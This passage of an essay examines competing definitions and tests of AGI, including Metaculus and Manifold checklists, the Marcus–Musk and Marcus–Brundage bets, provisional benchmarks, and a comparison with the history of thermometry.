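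Generality and performance also depend on each other. The system in the invented example reaches the 50th percentile of skilled people on three tasks, the 60th on two and the 90th on none, so its breadth is a curve that falls as the standard rises. Morris and colleagues recommend publishing something close to this curve when they ask developers to report the mix of levels a model reaches on different tasks. That would tell readers more than a single box in either table.

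### Can a definition of general intelligence exclude most humans?

Some people would call a system an AGI only if it could do half of all jobs. OpenAI's definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", sets a similar standard. No human could meet it, since even a good accountant, for example, cannot also fly airliners, perform surgery and translate Korean.

One side of the dispute considers this absurd, because people are the standard example of general intelligence and a definition that excludes them must be about something else. Such a definition can also mislead the public. If a newspaper reports that AI is far from "human level", readers will think it cannot do what they can do, when it has only failed a test that they would fail too.

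The other side cares about what AGI would do to the world. Most of the hopes and fears people attach to the term, such as mass unemployment, involve machines that can do the work of whole professions. Because a company can run a million copies of an AI, every job the AI can do matters at once, which isn't true of a human worker. On this view, a machine with the abilities of one average adult would not deserve a term that people have used for years to describe something much more powerful.

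Both sides have a point, but they use "AGI" to mean different things. The ability to do half of all jobs is a useful milestone for an economist or a lawmaker, but it is a bad test of whether a mind is general, because it rules out every mind that everyone agrees is general.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, had a version of this argument in 2023. Legg wrote that by AGI he meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do, and that it was not too far off. He added that some people now wanted a standard that most humans would fail, and that this showed how much progress AI had made.

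Marcus replied that Legg was the one who had moved the goalposts, with a definition that "drops the basketball rim from 10 feet to 7". Most people are terrible at long multiplication, he argued, but they expect a calculator to be right every time, not just better than the average person. Marcus wanted AGI to be at least as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence, and he recalled that Legg had not objected to this about 18 months earlier. He added that the field had generally found the criteria he proposed for a bet at that time reasonable, even though ordinary people could not meet two of them.

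The calculator is a weak analogy because it shows what people want from a product, not what makes something intelligent. A calculator that never makes a mistake still lacks the general intelligence of someone who cannot multiply large numbers in their head.

Marcus's point about reliability is stronger, and it does not depend on expert standards. Suppose an AI writes better summaries than most people but invents a fact in one out of every twenty. Few office workers would make things up that often, and an employer would notice, but a test based on typical performance can miss the problem. Marcus also listed things that ordinary people could do and the AI of 2023 could not, such as driving in unusual circumstances and answering questions about a film they had just watched. By his account, AI was not close even to Legg's standard.

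Legg's standard changed over time. Later in 2023 he co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, whose Competent level requires the median performance of skilled adults. On any task that most people have never learned, that is higher than typical performance. In 2026, in a paper with Burnell and others, he returned to a standard closer to the typical person.

The dispute is easier to settle if the test measures what a system can learn to do rather than what it can already do. A typical adult cannot do most jobs today but could learn many of them with the right training. A system could count as an AGI if it could do any job at a computer as well as a typical person who had received the same training. Most people would meet this standard, and a system that met it would still matter to the economy. Ng's test already includes a training period, but it then compares the AI with a skilled professional rather than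 with a beginner who took the same course.

The meaning of "the same training" is less clear. A new call-centre worker may never have read a manual for the centre's software, while a language model may have read hundreds. If that reading counts as training, the model has had far more than any person. Otherwise, developers can prepare a model for thousands of jobs in advance and present each one as something it learned in a week. Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for everything it knew beforehand, but nobody can calculate how large the reduction should be.

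## Checklists written for forecasts and bets

Questions like this one cause trouble on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events with play money. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve to yes if "industry experts" agreed that weak AGI had arrived. One trader wanted to bet but refused to accept this rule, arguing that industry experts are biased. A reader commenting on a bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2022 thought Marcus would recognise real AGI, but asked how he could get Musk to admit that a system fell short.

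The usual remedy is to list some tasks and let a referee check whether an AI has done them. This changes the definition of AGI. People who write such lists prefer tasks with a clear result, such as an exam score, to tasks that matter more but are hard to judge. They also have to choose the tasks years before anyone knows which ones will be easy for machines. Forecasters then predict when an AI will complete the list, so someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2027, but expects one of the tasks to go unattempted until 2030, should answer 2030.

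### Four tasks for "weakly general" AI

The best-known lists are on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts and scores them for accuracy. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for a single system that can do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about pronouns;
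- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

Anthony described all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, although three quarters of the students who take the SAT fall short of the third. The title of the Metaculus question has also changed. Its web address still contains the words "artificial general intelligence", but the current title refers only to "weakly general AI". A system that did the four tasks would have counted as an AGI under the old title.

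In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. Anthony wanted one model rather than three, but this is a minor problem because the newest can presumably do what the older two did. A strict referee could also reject each of the three passes, which is a larger problem.

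**The Turing test.** *On the Loebner Silver Prize* describes the traditional Loebner final, in which a program faced each of four judges for 25 minutes alongside a human, and won silver if it fooled half of the judges. If each judge can only guess, the chance of fooling at least two out of four is 11/16, so even a perfect imitator would miss the silver medal almost a third of the time. It is hard to see how any system could pass such a test "reliably". Steve Worswick, whose program Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, noticed that a contestant also has to hide some of its knowledge, because a program that knows the exact population of Norway gives itself away.

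The organisers held the competition once more in 2019, without judges, and then stopped. As a result, a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), was resolved as "Ambiguous" about a month after it opened. Anthony's wording still works because it refers only to a test "of the type" that would win, but someone has to decide which tests are of that type. Metaculus administrators looked at old transcripts, saw that judges had asked Winograd schema questions, and concluded that the judges must be reasonably well informed and try to catch the machine.

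GPT-4.5's result came from an easier test. As a trader pointed out in Manifold's *AGI When?*, participants took it for the human 73% of the time, but after conversations of only five minutes. Five minutes is long enough for Turing's own prediction, as a commenter on *Large language models pass the Turing test* conceded, but it is a fifth of the time that each Loebner judge had. Forecasters were unsure how a referee would rule, and put the chance of a pass at 60% when Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* closed.

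**Winograd schemas.** In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. People find this easy because they know how objects fit into containers. The designers hoped that a system could not find the answers from statistics about large amounts of text, but the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that statistical methods did far better than anyone had anticipated. A score of 90% is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the designers intended.

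Mollick's choice of GPT-3 also looks wrong. Anthony's example of a robust set was Winogrande, which is larger and harder than the original. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 scored 77.7% on Winogrande, and the model came close to 90% only on the original puzzles. Current models very probably meet the criterion, but the date of the first pass depends on which set the referee accepts.

**The SAT.** OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. But the rule also limits the training data to ten exams, which a referee cannot check because developers of leading models rarely publish their training data. Practice exams are all over the internet, so a model trained on web pages has probably seen far more than ten. A referee would have to either ignore the limit or fail nearly every large language model for a reason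 unrelated to its mathematics.

In **Montezuma's Revenge**, the player explores an underground temple full of traps, and points are so rare that a program learning from its score gets almost no guidance. Anthony's *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017) had already asked about the game, and in 2018 forecasters expected success by June 2019. Forecasters were also too optimistic in Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021). Their median forecast for February 2023 was 1.08 million points, but the actual record was 43,791. The record had been about the same a year earlier, perhaps because researchers had lost interest.

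OpenAI announced in 2018 that one of its programs had sometimes found all 24 rooms, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. This item is the closest to Chollet's idea of intelligence, because the hard part is learning quickly. Developers have less reason to attempt it than any other item, since few customers want a model that plays a game from 1984. A participant in *Is weakly general AI already possible?* thought it would be amusing if a text-based system failed on that technicality.

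The forecasts fit this explanation. When Manifold opened its market on weak AGI, the median forecast on Metaculus was October 2025. By late October 2025, it had moved to October 2027. Forecasters were probably paying more attention to the tasks that remained, since AI had not become worse in the meantime.

Anthony tried to stop developers from simply combining four specialised programs by requiring the system to be "unified" enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. But a developer could train one language model on exactly these four tasks. It would be a single network that could discuss its answers, but it might still be worse than its predecessor at everything else.

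### A model Ferrari

Seven months after Anthony's question, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, opened one with harder tasks, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). It also required one unified system. His checklist names a coding benchmark published in 2021, so he must have revised it after the question opened.

| Task | Status |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test that allows text, images and audio, with judges who try to expose the machine | No known pass |
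| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people | No known demonstration |
| Average 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Average reached; the rule for each subject is harder to check |
| Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, at the first attempt | Probably within reach; no known qualifying score |

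Google reported an average of 90.0% on MMLU for its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023. But developers usually publish only the average, and a system that scored 74% in one subject would fail. Developers have also mostly moved on from APPS to harder coding benchmarks, so a model that could easily pass APPS may never have an official score on it.

Barnett's rules for settling the question partly deal with such gaps. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system*, which copies them, any one of three things is enough: a public demonstration of all four tasks, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could do them, or a majority vote by Barnett and two AI experts he chooses. This means nobody has to test a system that would obviously pass. It also lets a company that wants to announce AGI supply the evidence, if others find it credible.

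All of these routes still require a robot. A system that wrote excellent software, ran a laboratory and talked like a person would not count if it could not fit small plastic parts together. A copy kept by Longterm Wiki shows that the question was still open on 15 March 2026, with a median forecast of September 2032.

In late October 2025 the median forecast was June 2033, more than five years later than the forecast for Anthony's list. Metaculus users also expected the first superintelligent AI 32.8 months after weak AGI, or about July 2030, which is nearly three years before the date forecast for the first general AI system. Medians from different groups of forecasters do not have to be consistent, and only 332 people answered the question about superintelligence. Still, the model car requirement probably explains part of the discrepancy, since a superintelligence might exist for some time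 before anyone gave it robotic hands that could assemble the car.

People disagree about whether Barnett's list is too hard or too easy. The software designer Andy Matuschak wrote that it seemed to describe a weak superintelligence. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a handful of traders put a 76% chance on a system being able to pass without deserving to be called AGI. The market's creator worried that a rigid system could do the listed tasks but never develop a new ability.

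### One long conversation

Barnett came to see his checklist as out of date. In July 2022 he opened a new question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), and recommended it as a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI. Of the checklist's tasks, it keeps only the conversation. "Long" means at least two hours. "Informed" means the judges and the human competitors are experts on how current AI systems fail. "Adversarial" means the judges try to expose the AI and the human competitors try to prove they are human.

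An AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human competitors. With five human competitors, it has to beat one of them. This makes an AI less likely to fail through bad luck than under the Loebner rule. A judge who cannot tell the AI from people and ranks all six at random will put it last one time in six. With ten such judges, the AI would pass more than 99% of the time. But Barnett allowed any format, and with ten judges and a single human competitor, the same AI would pass only about 62% of the time.

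Judges in the new test can ask about anything, including puzzles they have just made up, so a developer cannot prepare a system for four known tasks. This also restores some of the breadth that a short list loses. The test does not depend on a prize that could close down or a list of exam questions that could leak, and it does not involve a model car.

Barnett's test lacks the easy scoring that makes checklists attractive. Anyone can compare an exam score with a pass mark, but the difficulty of a conversation depends on the judges. Someone has to recruit experts and pay for many hours of their time, and Metaculus administrators have to decide whether the test was well designed. A failure is also less informative than a missed checklist item, which identifies a specific weakness, because judges may unmask a system either for reasoning badly or for knowing more than a human would. An AI could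 also pass without being able to do anything in the physical world, which some people would consider a drawback and others the purpose of the test.

In October 2025 the question was still open, with a median forecast of May 2029, which implies a slightly better than even chance before 2030. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, had asked about a similar test, taken from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Forecasters put the chance of an AI passing that test at 85%. Replacing the checklist with a Turing test did not end arguments over details.

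### Marcus offers Musk a bet

Musk said in 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029. Gary Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it, and other backers soon raised the stake to $500,000. Musk did not reply. Marcus considered the term "AGI" too vague for a bet. He therefore named five things that he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029:

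- watch a film and say accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI managed three of the five tasks. This rule is better than requiring all of them, because no single task can prevent a win. Suppose each task independently has an 80% chance of being done by some date. AI would then have a 41% chance of completing a list of four tasks, but a 94% chance of completing at least three out of five. Real tasks are not independent, so the true gap is smaller. The rule also weakens a reader's complaint to Marcus that AGI might exist and still fail the cooking test because it lacked a good enough robot.

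Marcus's terms also left a gap, because three separate programs could each have done one of the three required tasks. In June 2024 he added that a single system must do all three. Forecasters on Metaculus later gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve at least three of the five tasks before 2030.

A bet can also set such a strict standard that one side can win easily. In 2024 Musk made a stronger prediction, which Marcus, in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, understood to mean that by the end of 2025 AI would do any intellectual work that any human can do. To win a bet against that, Marcus needed only one task that the best humans could do and AI could not.

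### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, which they say range from what ordinary adults can do to the limits of the most proficient people.

| Expected of | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
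| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. At these odds, Brundage should expect to lose money unless his chance of winning is above 91%. An early forecast in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%.

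They left out robotics so that the bet would not depend on hardware. They also allowed for tasks that nobody attempts by counting an AI as able to do a task if someone *could* get it to do so at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. That is fairer than Anthony's rule, but the judges may have to decide what would have happened in an experiment that nobody ran.

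Many readers complained that the list requires more than AGI. The first two rows contain only six tasks, so an AI that mastered all of them would still need two from the last row. One reader thought that books, screenplays and discoveries of that quality verged on superintelligence, and told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal. The complaint is right if the bet is meant to define AGI. But Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, which is reasonable. A win for Marcus would not be evidence that AGI had not arrived, since a system could succeed at fewer than eight tasks and still be more capable than almost anyone.

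Other complaints concern how the tasks would be judged. One commenter on the Marcus and Brundage bet pointed out that an AI might, by luck, write a single legal brief without inventing a case, and that the rules do not say how often it has to succeed. Another noted that 10,000 lines of an operating system are much harder to write than 10,000 lines of an ordinary website. The "bug-free" requirement is also hard to apply, because judges can find a bug but can rarely prove that there are none. Several readers disagreed about what happens in certain films. Marcus replied that for a deliberately ambiguous scene, he would accept a good account of the considerations on each side.

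The mathematics task changed after the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to it. The revised version requires the AI to convert 20 papers from different areas. The proofs may rely only on results that are already in computer-checked libraries or can be reached from them by reading a limited number of extra pages. Marcus and Brundage left that number to be announced.

Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2 September 2026) that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he had predicted that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025. Marcus is one of the two people in the bet, and he did not go through the tasks one by one.

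The evidence on video games is mixed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that AI struggled to learn a complex board game from experience. Yet Zeng and colleagues' software, running Claude Fable 5, had finished the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people needed. Whether that result counts depends on how much extra software the judges allow.

AI has progressed faster in mathematics. By August 2026 Litt had conceded his own bet about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal (Be Giant, *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*). In November, less than three months after Marcus's count, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the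 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Even this may not earn Brundage a point. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the task requires a "paradigm-shifting" discovery with "little or no human involvement". The judges would have to decide whether a proof can be paradigm-shifting and how much Alpöge contributed.

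## Why researchers publish AGI tests they call incomplete

The mathematics task in Marcus and Brundage's bet improved because they published a flawed version and a mathematician objected to it. Some researchers deliberately seek this kind of correction by publishing provisional benchmarks, which they say from the start they expect to revise or replace.

In 2010, when AGI was still a small field, Rohrer argued for publishing incomplete tests in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*. Outsiders kept asking AGI researchers what they were trying to do and how they would know when they had done it, and the researchers had no agreed answer. Psychologists had studied human intelligence for much longer without agreeing on a measure, so he saw little point in waiting for consensus. He proposed seven criteria for a good benchmark, including breadth, low cost and simplicity, and called them a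 "straw man" that he hoped others would criticise and replace.

The argument for provisional benchmarks goes roughly like this:

1. People who mean different things by "AGI" talk past each other.
2. A concrete test exposes the difference, because people can say whether a system that passed would be an AGI.
3. A flawed test draws out counterexamples that an abstract discussion does not.
4. So researchers should publish a draft before it is right.

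People often mean different things by AGI. In 2022 some said that it would never exist, while others said that Gato, a DeepMind system that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm, already was one. Two such people might expect the same from AI over the next few years and still give opposite answers about when AGI will arrive. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It* recommends that the term usually come "with an asterisk, and a benchmark".

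Vague terms are not always harmful, though. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* compares AGI to a holiday in New York. Friends who are far away all know which direction to travel, and they need to settle whether they meant the state, the city or a particular Broadway theatre only when they get close. The post concludes from today's arguments about the word that AGI must be close. Those arguments are weak evidence, since Rohrer's colleagues could not agree on their goal in 2010 either.

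Rohrer's examples show why concrete tests attract better criticism. Everyone agrees that a benchmark should reflect the goals of the people who use it, but a specific measure can fail to do so. If a company that cares about safety measures its success by the number of reported injuries, it would do best if nobody worked. If researchers measure intelligence by how well a system maximises rewards, a machine that went from matching people to matching rats could count as more intelligent, because rats sometimes beat people at weighing risk and reward. These flaws become obvious only once someone has proposed the measure.

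The conclusion also depends on somebody using the criticism to improve the test, and on the flawed version doing little harm in the meantime.

### Eighteen kinds of AGI

In 2022 a self-described layman posted 18 named definitions of AGI on an online forum so that people could say which one they meant. The author called the list rough and incomplete, asked for corrections, and hoped an AI researcher would help turn it into a citable journal article.

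The definitions vary widely. "Nano AGI" only has to beat chance on a multiple-choice test it was not trained on. "Truck AGI" has to drive a truck across the United States, and "Lawyer AGI" has to beat a human lawyer in court. "Impossible AGI" is for people who would never accept that a machine is generally intelligent. The list also includes Anthony's and Barnett's checklists from Metaculus.

Criticism changed at least one entry. The third definition originally covered any system that could beat chance at two or more tasks. A critic pointed out that this was almost trivially weak and open to contradictory interpretations. The author revised the definition to require average human performance on at least two tests designed for people.

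Another commenter pointed out that a system barely better than a guesser could qualify as a Nano AGI just by taking a longer test. A Nano AGI has to beat chance by a statistically significant margin, and the margin needed shrinks as the number of questions grows. If each question has four possible answers, a guesser will get about 25% right. To beat chance at the usual 5% level, a system needs 9 correct answers (45%) on a 20-question test, but less than 26% on a 10,000-question test.

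The most useful exchange was about a definition from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which requires a system to do any intellectual task that a human can. The author complained that no human could meet this standard. One commenter replied that it could describe humans in aggregate. Another answered that it would then be a bad test for a single machine, but that it suggested asking when AI systems will collectively be able to do everything that people collectively can. None of the 18 definitions covered this question.

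The test that requires an AI to be able to replace people in half of all jobs drew a similar response. A commenter claimed that, given knowledge of every language, they could do more than half of human jobs after about three weeks of training. Someone else replied that this was probably true of the jobs that half of all people have, but not of half the occupations in an official classification. Both exchanges support the argument for publishing drafts, because they uncovered an ambiguity the author had missed.

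A participant in the first public competition on Chollet's ARC puzzles reported that contestants had gamed the test by trying large numbers of possible solution strategies, and suggested that an open-ended or interactive version might solve this. The 2026 version of ARC is interactive, and a speaker in a talk published by AI Engineer argued that any test of human-like intelligence "needs to be interactive by design". Nothing suggests that the participant's comment influenced the new version or the speaker, and Chollet had proposed something similar in 2019. The participant learned of the flaw by competing on ARC, not by reading the list, so a draft test that people can run may attract better criticism than a description of one.

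The list improved less than the discussion did. Barnett pointed out that he had written a better question, but his old checklist stayed on the list. Another commenter's favourite test, in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's home, was never added. An amateur with no deadline or co-authors has little reason to keep revising, so publishing a draft achieves more if someone has agreed to maintain it.

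### A new exam every year

Metaculus, the forecasting site, was better placed to maintain a test. In Metaculus' *Annual AGI Benchmarking Event*, also from 2022, it announced that it was strongly considering testing the most general AI systems once a year, and asked for ideas. It wanted a benchmark that would:

- involve a wide range of AI researchers and give them a focus for discussing the future of AGI;
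- measure how adaptable a system is, not just how well it does on tasks known in advance;
- provide forecasting questions that last for one year;
- give clues about which abilities an AGI is likely to have;
- rank systems by how general they are, instead of only passing or failing them;
- detect differences between the weakly general systems that already existed.

The organisers would change the tasks every year without telling developers what was coming, to test what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization. The yearly change would also give them a regular chance to replace bad tasks, and forecasters could check each year how accurate their predictions had been.

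But changing the tasks makes it harder to measure progress. If the best score rises from 40% one year to 55% the next, the systems may have improved or the tasks may have become easier. Metaculus could have dealt with this by also giving each new set of tasks to the previous year's systems. If the previous year's best system also scored 55% on the new tasks, the rise would not be a sign of progress.

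One commenter pointed out that the most convincing tasks, such as driving a car past an unfamiliar road sign, are hard to turn into a benchmark. They suggested splitting these tasks into steps and testing each one, but recognised that this would be a lot of work for everyone. Another commenter had decided not to submit an idea to BIG-bench, a public collection of tasks for language models, because they feared developers would optimise for it. They wondered whether companies could agree not to record test questions that passed through their systems.

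The event seems never to have taken place. Metaculus apparently announced neither a first edition nor a cancellation, so it is unclear why. In 2024 Metaculus hosted *AI Benchmarks*, a series in which people forecast how AI would do on tests that others had made. The same year it started a contest for AI forecasters. According to a summary of Metaculus' *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, the prizes came to $120,000, and each round had 250 to 500 yes-or-no questions about future events. Metaculus reported that in the last quarter of 2024, 44 bots answered 402 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 122 of them for comparison.

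Metaculus may not have intended this contest as a replacement, but it keeps one of the best features of the 2022 plan. Developers cannot train a system on the answers, because the events have not happened yet. New questions are also becoming easier to produce. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves forecasting questions automatically.

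Bosse and colleagues call forecasting "a robust measure of general intelligence", which seems too strong. Forecasting questions can be about any subject, and answering them well takes both knowledge and judgment. But a system could be excellent at predicting elections and still be unable to learn a simple game. The annual event was meant to reveal that kind of weakness.

### A map with white space

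The most ambitious of these drafts is *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap that twelve researchers developed around a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. They wanted to chart a route to AGI but found that they had no agreed starting point or destination, so they drew a map of child development instead. One axis follows Jean Piaget's stages, from a baby learning to grasp things to a teenager reasoning about hypothetical events. The other uses Lev Vygotsky's ideas about how children learn from other people and the tools of their culture.

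They then placed seven possible tests on the map:

- learning many different video games, including some that the developers have not seen;
- attending a preschool, either as a robot or in a virtual world;
- working through a school reading curriculum and passing the usual assessments;
- retelling a story in another form, such as a film sequence, or describing a film in words;
- joining a real high-school class as a character on a screen;
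- making coffee in a stranger's home;
- doing the jobs in Nilsson's employment test.

The coffee test comes from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever pass it. The robot has to knock on the door of a home, explain why it is there, find the kitchen and make coffee the way the householder likes it. It can ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Adams and colleagues estimated that a 10-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice.

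They wrote that their requirements for AGI should not be considered "final or set in stone", but that "we must start somewhere". Under the heading "Remaining Whitespace", they listed areas that needed more attention, including art, negotiation, leadership, and complicated practical work such as rescues. They also thought their list of competencies was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI, so good results could only be evidence of it, not proof.

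Their suggestions for measuring progress are less cautious. They thought developers could claim very substantial progress if their system did well in half of the competency areas, across several of the tests, and could claim to be almost there at 90%. But one of the 14 areas is memory, so a system that could do everything on the list except remember would cover 13 of them, or 93%. Hendrycks and his co-authors ran into the same problem with their AGI Score more than a decade later. A percentage of an incomplete list is also a poor measure of how much is left to do, since nobody knows how long the complete list would be.

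Adams and colleagues also anticipated the "big switch statement" problem, in which a developer writes a separate program for each task and adds a simple switch to choose between them. To prevent this, they proposed defining tasks broadly and leaving the details open, for example by using an arbitrary preschool instead of one the developers had studied. This makes cheating harder, but it also makes results harder to compare, because some preschools are easier than others.

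They deliberately did not say which abilities an AI should acquire first. Some researchers wanted to start with perception and movement, as babies do, and others with language and logic. Leaving this open turned out to be wise, because language models learned to pass school exams while robots were still struggling with unfamiliar kitchens. The video-game test also remains relevant, and ARC-AGI-3 follows much the same plan. The main difference is that ARC-AGI-3 players have to work out the goal for themselves, whereas in the 2012 version players would have seen their score as they played.

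A proposed test can remain a draft for a long time. Rohrer (2011), in *Accelerating progress in Artificial General Intelligence*, kept all seven of his original criteria, narrowed the goal to interaction with the natural world, and outlined two benchmarks. In one, a human coach directs a machine through a new task in an unfamiliar place. He noted that both needed further definition before anyone could use them.

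### How to build a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Thermometers are a well-documented case of bad measures that led to good ones. Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science at Cambridge, tells their story in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. He started by asking how anyone knows that a thermometer is correct, as he explains in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, one would have to compare its volume with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer one already trusts. A good theory of heat could also settle the matter, but physicists need thermometers to test such theories.

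Scientists got out of this circle gradually, starting with their own sense of hot and cold. Then they made thermoscopes, glass tubes of liquid with no numbers on them, and trusted them because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. Before long, they were using thermoscopes to correct the sense of touch. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives a single reading, so scientists trusted it over touch.

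To measure temperature in numbers, scientists needed fixed points, but even the boiling point of water was not fixed. In 1776, when the Royal Society set up a committee on the problem, the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on where water boiled. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Scientists eventually adopted the steam above boiling water, at a specified pressure, as a more reliable standard.

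Thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points still disagreed in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, gives these readings in degrees Celsius:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing which liquid was right, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers disagreed. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 354°C and another, made with a different glass, read 360.5°C. Changing the density of the air inside air thermometers shifted their readings by only about 0.3°C at most. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it did not prove that they were correct.

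Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn something, and then correct the standard. This partly answers the worry that no accepted theory explains which AGI test to trust when tests disagree, since Regnault had no such theory either.

### Are AGI tests like early thermometers?

The comparison with thermometers supports the modest conclusion that researchers don't need to wait for a flawless test before they start measuring. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also draws guidance from the history of measurement, and calls the measurement of AI "nascent". But there are several reasons to doubt that AGI tests will develop as thermometers did.

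Regnault's check depends on a body having only one temperature at a time, so that if two thermometers disagree, at least one must be wrong. This doesn't hold for AGI tests if general intelligence is a profile of separate abilities. Two tests can then disagree and both be right, because they may measure different abilities. AGI tests do badly on the check in any case, as the gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index shows.

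When the thermoscope and the sense of touch disagreed, scientists came to trust the thermoscope. When AI tests have disagreed with human judgment, researchers have usually trusted their judgment. After programs did well on the pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas, researchers concluded that the puzzles required less common sense than they had thought, not that the programs had it. They were probably right. But if researchers overrule a test whenever its results surprise them, it can do little to correct their concept of intelligence.

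A published benchmark can also become less accurate through use because AI developers change their systems in response to it, whereas mercury behaves the same whether or not a physicist measures with it.

The most serious limitation is that nobody could have known in advance that thermometry would succeed. As Granados Mateo explains, the justification for the early standards came later, from the corrections they made possible. Chang accepts that iteration can also fail, citing alchemists' attempts to make gold. AGI researchers can't yet tell whether their work resembles early thermometry or alchemy.

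Psychiatry may be a closer comparison than physics. Psychiatrists told Chang they worried that their diagnostic categories might not describe anything real, because the categories changed with every edition of the standard manual. He answered that changing categories are acceptable as long as each revision builds on the last, and that a stable classification is worth having even if a better one exists. By this standard, a new AGI test should correct a known fault in an earlier one. The successive versions of ARC-AGI do this, but most of the 18 definitions on the 2022 list do not.

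### More definitions, same argument

One commenter compared that list of 18 definitions to an xkcd comic in which people try to unify 14 competing standards and end up with 15. New definitions of AGI likewise add to the old ones instead of replacing them. Several of the 18 were also near duplicates of definitions that the author had not mentioned. The commenter thought it would be more helpful to catalogue the existing definitions.

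Later events mostly support this. Ng proposed another test in 2026, and *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* makes the same complaint about demanding definitions as the list's author. Researchers have at least produced something like the catalogue in *Unsocial Intelligence*, where Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart classify existing definitions of AGI and examine the values and assumptions behind them.

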